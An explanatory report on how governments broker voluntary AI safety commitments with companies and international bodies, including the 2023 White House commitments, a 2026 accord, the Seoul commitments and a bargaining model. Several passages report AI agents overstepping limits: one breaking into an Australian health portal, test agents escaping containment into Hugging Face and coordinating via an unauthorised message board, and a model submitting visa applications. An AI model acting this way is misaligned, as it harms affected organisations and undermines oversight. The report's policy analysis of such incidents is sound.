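# Government as a Bridge Between the AI Industry and International Organisations on Transparency and Safety

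## Why companies and international bodies need an intermediary

Governments act as intermediaries between AI companies and international organisations when they persuade companies to make safety promises, present those promises to other states, and help check whether the companies keep them. The practice in its present form dates from July 2023, when seven American companies made eight promises to the White House. The G7, the OECD, the United Nations and several government testing laboratories have since become involved. Nearly all of this is voluntary, because no treaty requires AI companies to explain themselves to an international body and no such body can compel them to.

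Most of the leading developers are American, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The United Nations University counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025 against 30 from China, and more than 5,400 data centres in the United States, over ten times the number in any other country. The American lead in quality is much smaller. *Inside the AI Index* (2026), a digest of Stanford University's annual AI survey, puts the best American model only 2.7% ahead of its Chinese rival in March 2026. An arrangement that runs through the US government therefore reaches most of the leading developers but not the Chinese ones, which are close behind.

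Private money pays for most AI development. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the US government put about $20.4 billion into AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024, while private investment in the United States came to $285.9 billion in 2025 alone. A government usually has to ask the company how a new model behaves, because the government neither built the model nor has a copy.

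AI companies' systems can affect other countries. In June 2026, OpenAI researchers set an agent (a model that carries out multi-step tasks by itself) to gather information about public spending on medicine. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent tried several techniques and got into a statistics portal of Australia's public health insurance scheme, where it opened non-public files. Australia has found no evidence that the agent reached personal information. OpenAI learned of the breach in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, in an email to a general mailbox. The country's cyber security centre heard of it five days later.

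An intermediary could have shortened only part of that delay. Until August OpenAI did not know what its own agent had done, and only better monitoring inside the company would have helped. After August, a named contact on each side would have made a difference, because the company knew what had happened but Australia did not. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for something similar when he addressed the UN Security Council on 23 September. He called for rapid incident reporting and for secure channels through which governments and technical experts could share information about threats (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). At the same meeting the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, asked for a common definition of an AI incident, which governments and companies do not yet have.

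### The international bodies and their limits

Most international organisations have states as members. They can address a company, invite it to take part and publish what it chooses to tell them, but their formal powers, where they have any, apply to governments.

The G7 is a group of seven rich democracies: the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain, France, Italy and Canada. It has no permanent staff and no founding treaty. It can publish a code and ask companies to follow it, as it did in 2023 with the Hiroshima code, a list of 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI, but it cannot penalise a company that ignores the code. It also needs another body to collect information from companies about their practices, so it turned to the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries that does economic research and sets guidelines. The OECD asks companies to describe their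 practices in a public questionnaire, the *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, which drew 25 reports in its first round. The OECD cannot require companies to answer or to let it inspect their models.

The United Nations has almost every state as a member, which gives it a legitimacy that the G7 lacks. The General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries and more than 1,000 other organisations attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The United Nations (2026) describes the Dialogue as a place to discuss cooperation and share good practice, so a company can speak there without taking on any obligations. The Security Council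 can bind states, but its orders reach companies only through the governments that carry them out, and the United States and China can each veto them.

The first government AI institutes formed an international network in November 2024. Its members include the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI, the US Commerce Department office that tests models under agreements with companies. The network can compare methods and organise joint tests, but access to an unreleased model depends on what each company has agreed with a national institute. Standards organisations, chiefly ISO and IEC in Geneva, write technical specifications with the help of company engineers, who take part through national delegations. A company can adopt a standard and pay an auditor to certify that it has done so, but it has to do this only if a law, contract or customer requires it.

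An international regulator with powers of its own would be the obvious remedy, but the United States opposes one. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that his government rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. A year later he warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). China, by contrast, called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Intermediaries are thus partly a substitute for a body that the two leading AI powers will not jointly create. The United States is the government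 best placed to act as an intermediary, but it is also the most wary that this role could lead to global governance.

### Frontier models, commitments, safety and transparency

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A promise about frontier models made in 2023 therefore covers different systems in 2026, and someone has to decide which ones.

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires a company to make. The promise does not in itself create a legal duty to keep it, but other law may still apply. For example, a consumer protection agency can in some circumstances treat a false public promise as deception.

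Safety here means preventing serious harm from a model, whether a person misuses it or it acts outside its operators' control. Xinhua reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the same two dangers to the Security Council and gave biological weapons as his example of misuse. The term does not cover copyright, jobs or the accuracy of everyday answers.

Transparency means that a company discloses how it builds, tests and guards its models. The term is of little use unless it also specifies who receives the information. Suppose a company finds that its new model can break into a type of software that hospitals use. If it tells the public everything, it helps attackers before anyone has repaired the software. If it tells one government in confidence, that government can warn the hospitals, though the public and other countries may learn nothing. Telling an international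 body falls between these two cases, because the information may reach dozens of governments, including rivals of the company's own. A cautious company will therefore tend to give such a body little beyond what it would also publish.

The public can have access to little of what a company knows about its models. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that 80 of the 95 most notable models of 2025 were released without their training code, the software used to produce them. This figure is at best a rough guide to safety transparency, since a company can withhold its code for commercial reasons and still publish its safety tests. But it shows how much of the ordinary evidence about a model stays inside the company. Information that a government holds privately doesn't fill this gap unless the government passes it on.

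### The five steps of a working bridge

An American company might promise to test every new frontier model, before release, for its ability to break into computer systems, and to delay the release if the model does too well. Kate Chaney's *Australia gains access to powerful AI amid questions about readiness* (2026), a news summary by an Australian member of parliament, notes that a 2026 executive order makes a similar request, asking companies to submit powerful models voluntarily for government cybersecurity tests. For the company's promise to mean anything to a government in Canberra or Nairobi, five things have to happen.

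1. A government obtains the commitment. Officials in Washington ask for the promise and haggle over the wording. "Every new frontier model" may or may not include an upgrade to an old one. "Test" may mean an afternoon's work by the company's own staff or a month's work by outside specialists.
2. The government puts the commitment to other governments. It presents the text at a G7 meeting, say, where its partners can ask for changes, bring in their own companies or build the promise into a common code. If this step fails, the promise remains a matter between one company and one capital.
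3. The company reports. After six months it states which models it tested, how, and what it found, and gives governments privately the details that would help an attacker.
4. Someone checks. A government institute runs its own tests on the model, or an auditor goes through the company's records. A report can describe a test accurately and still not reveal that the test was too easy.
5. A breach has a consequence. Suppose the company skips the tests because a competitor is about to overtake it. The government might publish the fact, withhold contracts or turn to whatever law applies. If it does nothing, every other company that made the promise learns that keeping it costs money and breaking it costs nothing.

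The steps depend on one another more than the list suggests. Nobody can punish a breach until someone finds it, and a checker can hardly find a breach of a promise so vague that any conduct satisfies it. The steps also involve different parties. A foreign ministry can manage the diplomacy in the second step, but the fourth needs people who know how to attack a computer network and a company willing to let them in.

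Events in July 2026 exposed another gap in the imagined promise. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, described a test in which OpenAI ran several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype, on a benchmark of maximum cyber capability. During the test, the models got into Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI software. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the UN's scientific panel reported that the agents had broken out of their testing environments and coordinated through an unauthorised message board. A company in that position could truthfully report that it had tested its models for cyber risk, even though the test had caused the harm. The wording in the first step therefore has to cover how the company contains a test, and the checker has to examine the containment as well as the scores.

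### Three arrangements

A company's home government has powers as an intermediary that no other government has. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two frontier models on national security grounds. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) recounts that the company shut them down worldwide and without notice. A government able to do that can presumably also get a company to answer questions. But the other G7 members learned that they could lose access to the models through a decision in which they had no part. *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) reports that, days later, leaders at the G7 summit in Evian discussed "trusted partner" access to American models. The home government would therefore pass on information about the models while also controlling access to them, and it has an interest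 in promoting its own AI industry.

Another government can take the role. Britain and South Korea did so in May 2024, when 16 companies from several countries made the Seoul commitments to them, and France used its presidency of the Security Council to convene the September 2026 briefing on frontier AI. Such a government can offer a company a respected platform and skilled testers. It can also set binding rules for its own market, as the European Union has done with its AI Act. But it cannot order an American company to hold back a model in the United States, and a company that dislikes the terms may stay away.

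Some companies deal with countries directly, without an intermediary. In a briefing for its minister, the Australian Department of Finance (2025) listed partnerships OpenAI had negotiated with the United Arab Emirates, Norway, Greece, Estonia and others. According to Chaney, Anthropic has given Australian organisations access to its Mythos model. Direct contact can be quick, and a small country does not have to wait for Washington to take an interest. But the company has a large say in whom it talks to, about what and when, and the Medicare email is also an example of direct dealing. After the Hugging Face incident, Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, complained in SBS News' *'Literally terrifying'* of "relying on the goodwill of OpenAI" for information. Altman conceded part of the point when he told the Security Council that the most important decisions "cannot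 be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

A single commitment can involve more than one arrangement. A company may make the commitment to its home government, report directly to the OECD, and let a British institute do the testing. Even contact that looks direct can depend on a government. Altman and Amodei were able to speak to the Security Council in person because France had called the meeting.

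### Timeline, 2023 to 2026

- July 2023: Seven US companies make the 2023 White House commitments.
- October 2023: The G7 publishes the Hiroshima code.
- November 2023: Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park.
- May 2024: Sixteen companies make the Seoul commitments to Britain and South Korea.
- November 2024: The network of government AI institutes holds its first meeting, in San Francisco.
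- February 2025: The OECD opens its reporting framework to companies.
- August 2025: The UN General Assembly creates the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.
- June 2026: Washington orders Anthropic to suspend two models; company heads join G7 leaders at Evian.
- July 2026: The Global Dialogue meets for the first time, in Geneva.
- September 2026: Company heads brief the Security Council; six US companies sign the 2026 White House accord.

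## How a government obtains commitments from companies

The White House has twice obtained a joint safety promise from the leading AI companies, in July 2023 and in September 2026. The first time, officials negotiated a fairly detailed text and discussed it with other governments. The second time, the head of one of the companies wrote the draft, and the government set dates for it two months later. A third set of promises, in December 2026, came out of a meeting called by King Charles, who has no regulatory power. What companies stood to lose by refusing largely explains how much each convenor obtained.

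### The White House commitments of 2023

In May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris called the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to the White House to discuss the risks of their products. Officials then agreed on written commitments with those four companies and with Amazon, Meta and Inflection, a start-up that made a chatbot. President Joe Biden announced them on 21 July. Eight more companies signed in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple followed in July 2024, which brought the total to 16.

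The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* lists eight things that the companies promised to do:

1. Have their own staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, a practice known as red-teaming. The tests cover weapons, hacking, self-copying and bias, among other things.
2. Work towards sharing information with each other and with governments about risks, dangerous new abilities and attempts to get round safeguards.
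3. Protect the weights of unreleased models against hackers and disloyal staff. (Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model.)
4. Reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses.
5. Develop watermarks or similar signals so that people can recognise AI-made sound and images.
6. Publish a report on each significant new model, covering its abilities, its limits, its safety tests and the uses it suits.
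7. Give priority to research on social risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Build AI that helps with large problems such as climate change and cancer.

Some of these promises are much easier for an outsider to check than others. Anyone can see whether a company has published a report on a new model, but there is no clear point at which it has stopped giving priority to research on social risks. The second promise is mostly to "work toward" something, though within a week it led Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to found the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practices.

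The largest gap is in the first promise, which commits companies to testing but not to any action if the results are bad. A company could find that its new model gives real help to someone designing a biological weapon, release the model anyway, and still have kept its promise. The text also has no deadlines, inspector or penalties, and compliance has been uneven.

One clause limits the promises about particular models to new and more powerful ones. For the seven companies that signed in July, this meant models more powerful than the industry's best, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company behind its rivals could therefore release its best model yet without those promises applying to it. The September version instead compared new models with the company's own most advanced model. That made more sense for signatories such as Adobe and Salesforce, which were unlikely ever to overtake GPT-4.

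Under the other clause, the companies intend the commitments to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues" come into force, in the White House wording. Congress has passed no such law. In October 2023 Biden issued an executive order requiring developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, but President Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. The revocation did not affect the commitments, because they were the companies' own. On a plain reading, they are still in force in December 2026. But the clause does not specify whose regulations count, and the European Union's AI Act and a California law on frontier models now cover some of the same issues. A company that wanted to drop its commitments could argue that the condition has been met.

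The text names no international organisation. It comes closest in pledges to engage with "governments, including the U.S. government" and to work with standards-setting bodies on marking AI content. Officials did the international work separately. The White House announced that it had consulted 20 other governments, including Britain, India, Japan and Kenya, about the commitments and wanted the commitments to support Japan's work in the G7. The G7 published the Hiroshima code three months later. The Biden administration therefore both obtained the commitments from companies and presented them to other states.

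### The accord of September 2026

Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced the idea for the second agreement to a conversation that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had at the White House state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. Zuckerberg was sitting next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Zuckerberg then talked to Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips AI companies use, and circulated a draft. Huang gathered support among the guests invited to a White House lunch on 29 September, and he and administration officials helped shape the text beforehand.

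Trump and six executives signed it that day: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. All of the companies except xAI had also made the 2023 commitments.

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, though Stan reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, were at the lunch. Both companies had been among the original seven in 2023. They also run much of the computing that other companies' models depend on, so the accord lacks a large part of "the whole industry" that Zuckerberg said it was for.

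The official title is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains that Trump ordered federal agencies on the same day to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The accord has one page of text and one of signatures. *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) reproduces most of the text. Each company promises four layers of control and audit. The table lists these beside the dates that the companies accepted in December.

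| Layer | What each company promised in September | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and use; stop them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Roadmap by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Team formed by 31 December 2026 |
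| External auditor | Have an independent outsider assess whether the controls work | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing an audit |
| Board committee | Have independent directors receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems | Aim to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

This document is narrower than the 2023 one. It omits watermarks, bias, privacy, bounties for outsiders and the protection of model weights. But it goes further in one respect, because the companies promised to monitor their models during training as well as at release. Mascellino connects the wording about hacking to disclosures by three of the signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems from a test environment, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents. The companies had good reason to start monitoring earlier, since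 red-teaming before release, the main safeguard in 2023, would have come too late to prevent these incidents.

The accord also assigns people to check the company's work. In 2023 a company promised to test its models and publish a report, but nobody was responsible for checking whether the tests were any good. Under the accord, an internal team examines the controls, and then an outside auditor does the same. Banks use this structure to manage financial risk. How well it works depends largely on the auditor's independence, and the company chooses and pays the auditor.

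The accord may, though, give people outside the company less information than the 2023 commitments did. The auditor and the internal team report to a committee of the company's own board. The wording that webindia123 quotes expresses the hope that the four layers will give the public confidence, but it contains no promise to publish the auditor's findings or send them to the government. A foreign safety institute could read a 2023-style report on a new model, but it would have to ask the company for the auditor's findings, and the company could refuse.

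Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding". He explained that "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*), and he expected the companies to police one another. "Morally binding" has no legal meaning, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism behind the accord. Asked who would deal with misuse, Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. He did not mention the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency that could treat a broken promise as deception.

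The signatories agreed that over time it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and they undertook to carry out the controls whether or not a law requires them. The 2026 commitments have no end date, whereas the companies that made commitments in 2023 said theirs would last until regulation arrived.

Webindia123 and Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quote the four layers, the companies' agreement to meet regularly about standards, and the passage on future laws, none of which mentions an international body. The closest the quoted text comes is an opening wish for a good future for "the American people and the world". The standards meetings are for the companies alone. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that the president turned down calls for joint safety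 work with China that same week. The White House had consulted 20 governments before it announced a text in 2023, whereas the 2026 agreement was a domestic one that Trump posted about on his social media account.

### The task force and its deadlines

When the companies signed the accord, nobody in government was responsible for following it up. Scribner and colleagues reported that Trump expected to choose an "AI czar" within days. On 4 October he announced a committee, the Super Intelligence Force. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reported that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the FTC would lead it. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, identified the intelligence director as Jay Clayton and listed Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among the members.

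The task force first acted before it had formally adopted a charter. It was responding to an incident in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the charter followed in mid-October. By then the task force had told the companies to report incidents of this kind and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, Stan, 2026). A 120-day clock starting in mid-October would run out in mid-February 2027.

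The task force and the six companies met on 3 December and agreed on the dates in the table above. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the commitments remain voluntary. Press accounts differ on how firm they are. *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse) calls the deadlines "binding" but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor, the news site that broke the story, which calls the accord itself "nonbinding". The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) says the companies must hold their first board committee meeting by the end of January, but the White House statement, as Stan reports it, says they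 only aim to. The weaker version is safer to rely on, because the companies can be held at most to what they agreed.

The News International reports that the roadmaps are to cover cybersecurity and biosecurity, and that each company must also publish a process for keeping its models out of systems they should not access. The publication requirement is important because it is one of the few parts of the arrangement that outsiders will be able to read.

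Dates make a promise easier to check. On 1 January 2027 a journalist can ask each of the six companies to name its auditor, and a company without one will have to admit it. Before December, nobody could have pointed to a day on which the promise was broken. But the dates mostly apply to the parts that are easy to fulfil. A company can hire an auditor on 31 December, give it a narrow contract and wait two years for the findings without missing a deadline.

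The task force's membership may matter as much as the dates. Stan lists Clayton as chair and Andrew Ferguson of the FTC as one of three vice chairs, so the agency that Trump passed over in September now has a seat on the body to which the companies report their progress. If a company falsely announced that it had an independent auditor, the FTC could in principle treat the announcement as deception. As an intelligence chief, Clayton is used to sharing sensitive information with allied governments, but he chooses what to share and with whom, and he is unlikely to prioritise an organisation such as the OECD or the UN.

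### The Dumfries House Principles

The day after the White House meeting, several of the same companies put their names to a British document. King Charles had invited leading figures from the industry to Dumfries House in Scotland in September. According to the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), the purpose was to see whether they could agree on principles that they would all champion. Ditchley, a private body that runs conferences on international affairs, then held confidential talks with the participants and published the result on 4 December at Buckingham Palace. According to D'Cruz's *The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published* (2026), the King was acting as founding president of the King's Foundation, a charity headquartered at Dumfries House.

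LaCasse names Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among the signatories of the ten principles, so Microsoft accepted this text after declining the one in Washington. The companies say they will make AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design" and keep humans in control of it. Other principles cover fairness, prudence, human dignity and the environment. According to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), people are to remain responsible for the most consequential decisions. The principles are not meant to establish a system of regulation.

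This is not a British government commitment. The King is head of state, but he cannot make a regulation, open an investigation or order a test, and by convention he stays out of policy disputes. He could offer an invitation that few executives would decline and a setting in which rivals could argue in private. In the speech that LaCasse quotes, he spoke afterwards of "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement". Such a meeting has some value, because companies that compete for the same customers and engineers rarely sit down to agree on what they owe the public, and a neutral host makes it easier.

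The wording differs from the accord's. A commitment to be "transparent by design" is much harder to break than one to "hire an external auditor by 31 December", because a company decides for itself how transparent it has to be. A convenor without power could perhaps have asked for dates and audits too, but the companies would have had little reason to agree.

### Why companies sign

*Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998), a paper on pollution by the economists Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli, explains why a business would accept a costly agreement that no law requires. A regulator offers a company a voluntary agreement. If the company refuses, the legislature may pass a law instead, which would cost the company more, partly because it would leave less freedom to choose the cheapest method. The company compares the certain cost of the agreement with the cost of a law that may not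 pass.

Call the cost of the promise V, the chance of legislation p, and the cost of the law to the company M. Refusing has an expected cost of p times M. The company therefore accepts if

V ≤ p × M.

V is only the extra cost of a promise, so it is zero when a company that already employs a red team promises to have one.

Some invented figures show how the rule works. Suppose a law would cost the company 100 units and has a 0.3 chance of passing. The company will then accept any promise that costs up to 30, so it signs one that costs 20 and refuses one that costs 45. If a serious accident doubles the chance of a law to 0.6, the limit rises to 60. The company now signs the promise it had refused, because the officials' threat of a law is stronger.

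Threatening a harsher law does not always help, because the legislature may be more reluctant to pass it. If the law would cost the company 200 but its chance of passage falls to 0.1, the most the company would spend on commitments to avoid it drops to 20.

The rule gives the most that a company will accept, which may be well above what it ends up promising. The government also has a minimum, below which it would rather risk relying on the legislature. Suppose that with p at 0.3 the government would settle for a promise costing the company 10. Any figure between 10 and 30 then leaves both sides better off than no agreement, and the outcome depends on who has more bargaining power. Writing the first draft is an advantage, so a text drafted by a company would probably come out nearer 10, and one drafted by officials nearer 30.

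The 2026 accord fits the model fairly well. The threat of legislation was weak in September because Trump opposed a federal law and Congress was at an impasse (Duball). Even the milder options would have left the industry in charge. *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026) describes two proposals for a regulator, neither run by the government, and reports that Zuckerberg had telephoned Trump about the matter. Government review of new models was also voluntary under a June executive order, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). With both p and M low, the model predicts a promise that commits the companies to little, and the one they signed had no dates or penalties.

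By December, p had risen. Democrats had won control of the next Congress, and LaCasse reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Bill Gates were already publishing their ideas for legislation. The companies then accepted dates. This one episode cannot show whether the higher p led to the firmer promise, because there were other possible causes in the same weeks. The task force had a deadline to meet, and The News International notes that the industry was shaken by news of an AI breakthrough against encryption.

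Companies fear lawsuits as well as legislation. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI was facing a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic warned investors in its draft prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", according to Duball. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of more than $2 trillion. A company in that position gains from being seen signing a safety accord at the White House, whatever Congress does. Such gains reduce V and can push it below zero, in which case the company will sign without any threat. This is probably the best explanation of the Dumfries House Principles. The King cannot legislate, so for him p times M is zero, and he could obtain only promises that were harmless or beneficial to the companies.

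The model also assumes that companies dislike regulation, but some say otherwise. Amodei, the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing frontier development, signed the accord and told reporters that it was only "a start", according to Basu. A law would also bind Anthropic's competitors. For a company that wants to be careful and fears being overtaken, this could make M small or even negative, and a threat to legislate would then put little or no pressure on it.

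#### Free riding

So far there has been one company. With several, each may hope that the others will make the promise and keep the legislature quiet.

In this example, again with invented figures, a law would cost each of six companies 100. Without an agreement, the chance of a law is 0.6. Each signature reduces that chance by 0.1, so it falls to zero if all six sign. The promise costs each signatory 40. The companies are better off if they all sign, because each would pay 40 to avoid an expected loss of 60.

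A company deciding alone has less reason to sign. If the other five sign, the chance of a law is already down to 0.1, so staying out costs the company an expected 10, while signing costs 40. It therefore stays out. It would do the same however many others signed, because its own signature always saves it 10 and costs it 40. All six companies therefore stay out, and each faces an expected loss of 60. Each would accept a commitment costing at most 10 if it decided alone, but up to 60 if all six agreed to sign together.

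A government can fix this by making its offer all or nothing. If officials announce that they will press for a law unless all six companies sign, each company knows that its own refusal would raise the chance back to 0.6, so the limit returns to 60. The companies must believe the threat, though, and it is awkward to punish five willing companies because the sixth refused.

The White House made no such condition in 2026. Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch but did not sign, and they will benefit as much as the signatories if the accord makes Congress less inclined to act. This is consistent with free riding, but the two companies may have had other reasons for not signing. Free riding would not necessarily make the accord fail. Na Li Dawson and Kathleen Segerson showed in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (2008) that an agreement can hold when only part of an industry bears the cost,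 provided that the participants still do better than they would under legislation.

#### Foreign companies

A government's threat is strongest against companies that cannot leave its jurisdiction. A company can avoid a foreign law by leaving that market, so the law can never cost it more than the market is worth.

Suppose that obeying a British safety law would cost an American developer 100, but its British business is worth only 15. The developer would leave Britain rather than obey, so M is 15. If the law were certain to pass, the company would accept a promise costing up to 15. With p at 0.6, the limit is 9, whereas the same chance of a law at home would raise it to 60. In a country where the company's business is worth 1, the limit is 0.6, which is hardly worth negotiating for. An international organisation that cannot legislate is in the same position as the King.

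Market size explains some of the exceptions. Cohere is Canadian and Stability AI is British, yet both signed the White House commitments in 2023, and neither could easily have done without American customers. No Chinese developer signed either American text. The European Union has about 450 million people, and few companies would abandon a market that large, so its threats are more effective than those of any one member state.

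The American government has other ways to pressure American companies, such as the June 2026 order that made Anthropic suspend two models. Smaller countries can improve their position by acting together. If ten of them, each worth 15 to the company, were ready to pass the same law, the company would lose 150 by leaving all ten. It would rather comply at a cost of 100, and M would be as high as in the United States.

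## Summits where companies make promises to several governments

A government whose market is too small to give it leverage over a company can still invite that company to a summit. Britain and South Korea did this in May 2024, and 16 organisations headquartered in six countries made the same promises to both governments.

A promise to one government depends on that government staying interested. The 2023 White House commitments lost their sponsor when the Biden administration left office. When companies make a promise at a summit, officials from every participating country know the wording and can ask about it later, even if the host country's government has changed. The next summit can also serve as a deadline. Because rivals sign the same text on the same day, a company has less reason to fear that it is restricting itself while its competitors hold off.

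The governments that hear companies' promises at a summit are not required to act on them. A different country usually hosts the next summit, and its leaders may have different priorities.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

At the first AI Safety Summit, governments and companies agreed to different things. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which describes the dangers of the most capable models but puts no duties on companies. The companies' agreement came from a smaller meeting on the second day and was about letting governments test new models before release. The British chair recorded the outcome in a statement, which the companies did not sign.

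Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) reports that four major developers agreed at Bletchley to open their systems for this testing. It also cites a late April 2024 Politico report that three of the four had not yet given the British institute access. Many governments had witnessed the agreement, but the companies had no deadline for handing over a model, so nobody could say they were late.

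### The Seoul commitments

Six months after Bletchley, the British and South Korean governments announced more specific promises. *AI Seoul Summit* (Jackson, 2024) reported that 20 governments, the European Commission and the United Nations sent representatives to the summit.

Nine of the 16 signatories were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Two were from South Korea (Naver and Samsung Electronics) and two from the United Arab Emirates (G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute). The others were Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France and Zhipu.ai of China. Seven signatories had not made the White House commitments. Zhipu was the most significant of these because it was the only Chinese developer.

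AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), held in a database of AI policy documents, contains the full text, which has eight numbered paragraphs under three outcomes. Under the first outcome, companies commit to identify, assess and manage the risks of their frontier models. Under the second, they commit to make themselves accountable by giving named roles and enough resources to this work. Under the third, they commit to be "appropriately transparent" to outsiders, including governments. Before the next summit, in France, each company also had to publish a safety framework explaining how it would deal with severe risks.

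Much of the rest of the Seoul text came from the White House promises. One paragraph lists all eight in shortened form, from red-teaming to work on the world's greatest challenges, and describes them as current best practice. The table compares three of the White House provisions with what the companies accepted in Seoul.

| Subject | White House, July 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Staff and outsiders attack new models to find dangerous behaviour | The same, plus risk assessments before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training |
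| A bad result | No action required | No development or release if the company cannot bring the risk below a threshold that it set beforehand |
| Publication | A report on each significant new model | The same, plus a safety framework by the French summit in February 2025 |

At the Seoul summit, the companies agreed to decide beforehand what level of risk would be intolerable. The rule on bad results was the main improvement because it filled the largest gap in the 2023 text.

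Suppose a company sets a threshold that none of its models may enable a biology graduate to make a dangerous virus. It tests how close each new model comes, perhaps by giving graduates laboratory problems with and without the model's help. If the model helps them a great deal, the company adds safeguards, such as training the model to refuse and screening users' requests, and tests again. The company may release the model if the safeguards work, but it has promised not to if it can find none that do.

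The threshold therefore applies to the risk that remains after safeguards, and the company estimates that risk itself. It could release a model with a dangerous ability because it wrongly trusts its filters. Each company also sets its own threshold, so one might withhold a model that its rival would release, and both would have kept the same promise. Outsiders must have something to measure, since the text says it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". That ought to rule out a threshold such as "unacceptable harm". However, a company may change its approach as the science develops if it publishes its reasons. On a plain reading, it could raise a threshold that its newest model was about to cross.

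The transparency provisions favour some governments over others. A company may leave details out of its public documents if publishing them would increase the risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. It should still share those details with "trusted actors", including its home government, defined as the government of the country where it has its headquarters. OpenAI would therefore share them with the US government, and Zhipu with the Chinese government. Most of the governments at Seoul had no such claim. Britain, for example, was not the home government of any of the 16 companies, so it would need a company to treat it as a trusted actor or would have to negotiate a separate testing agreement.

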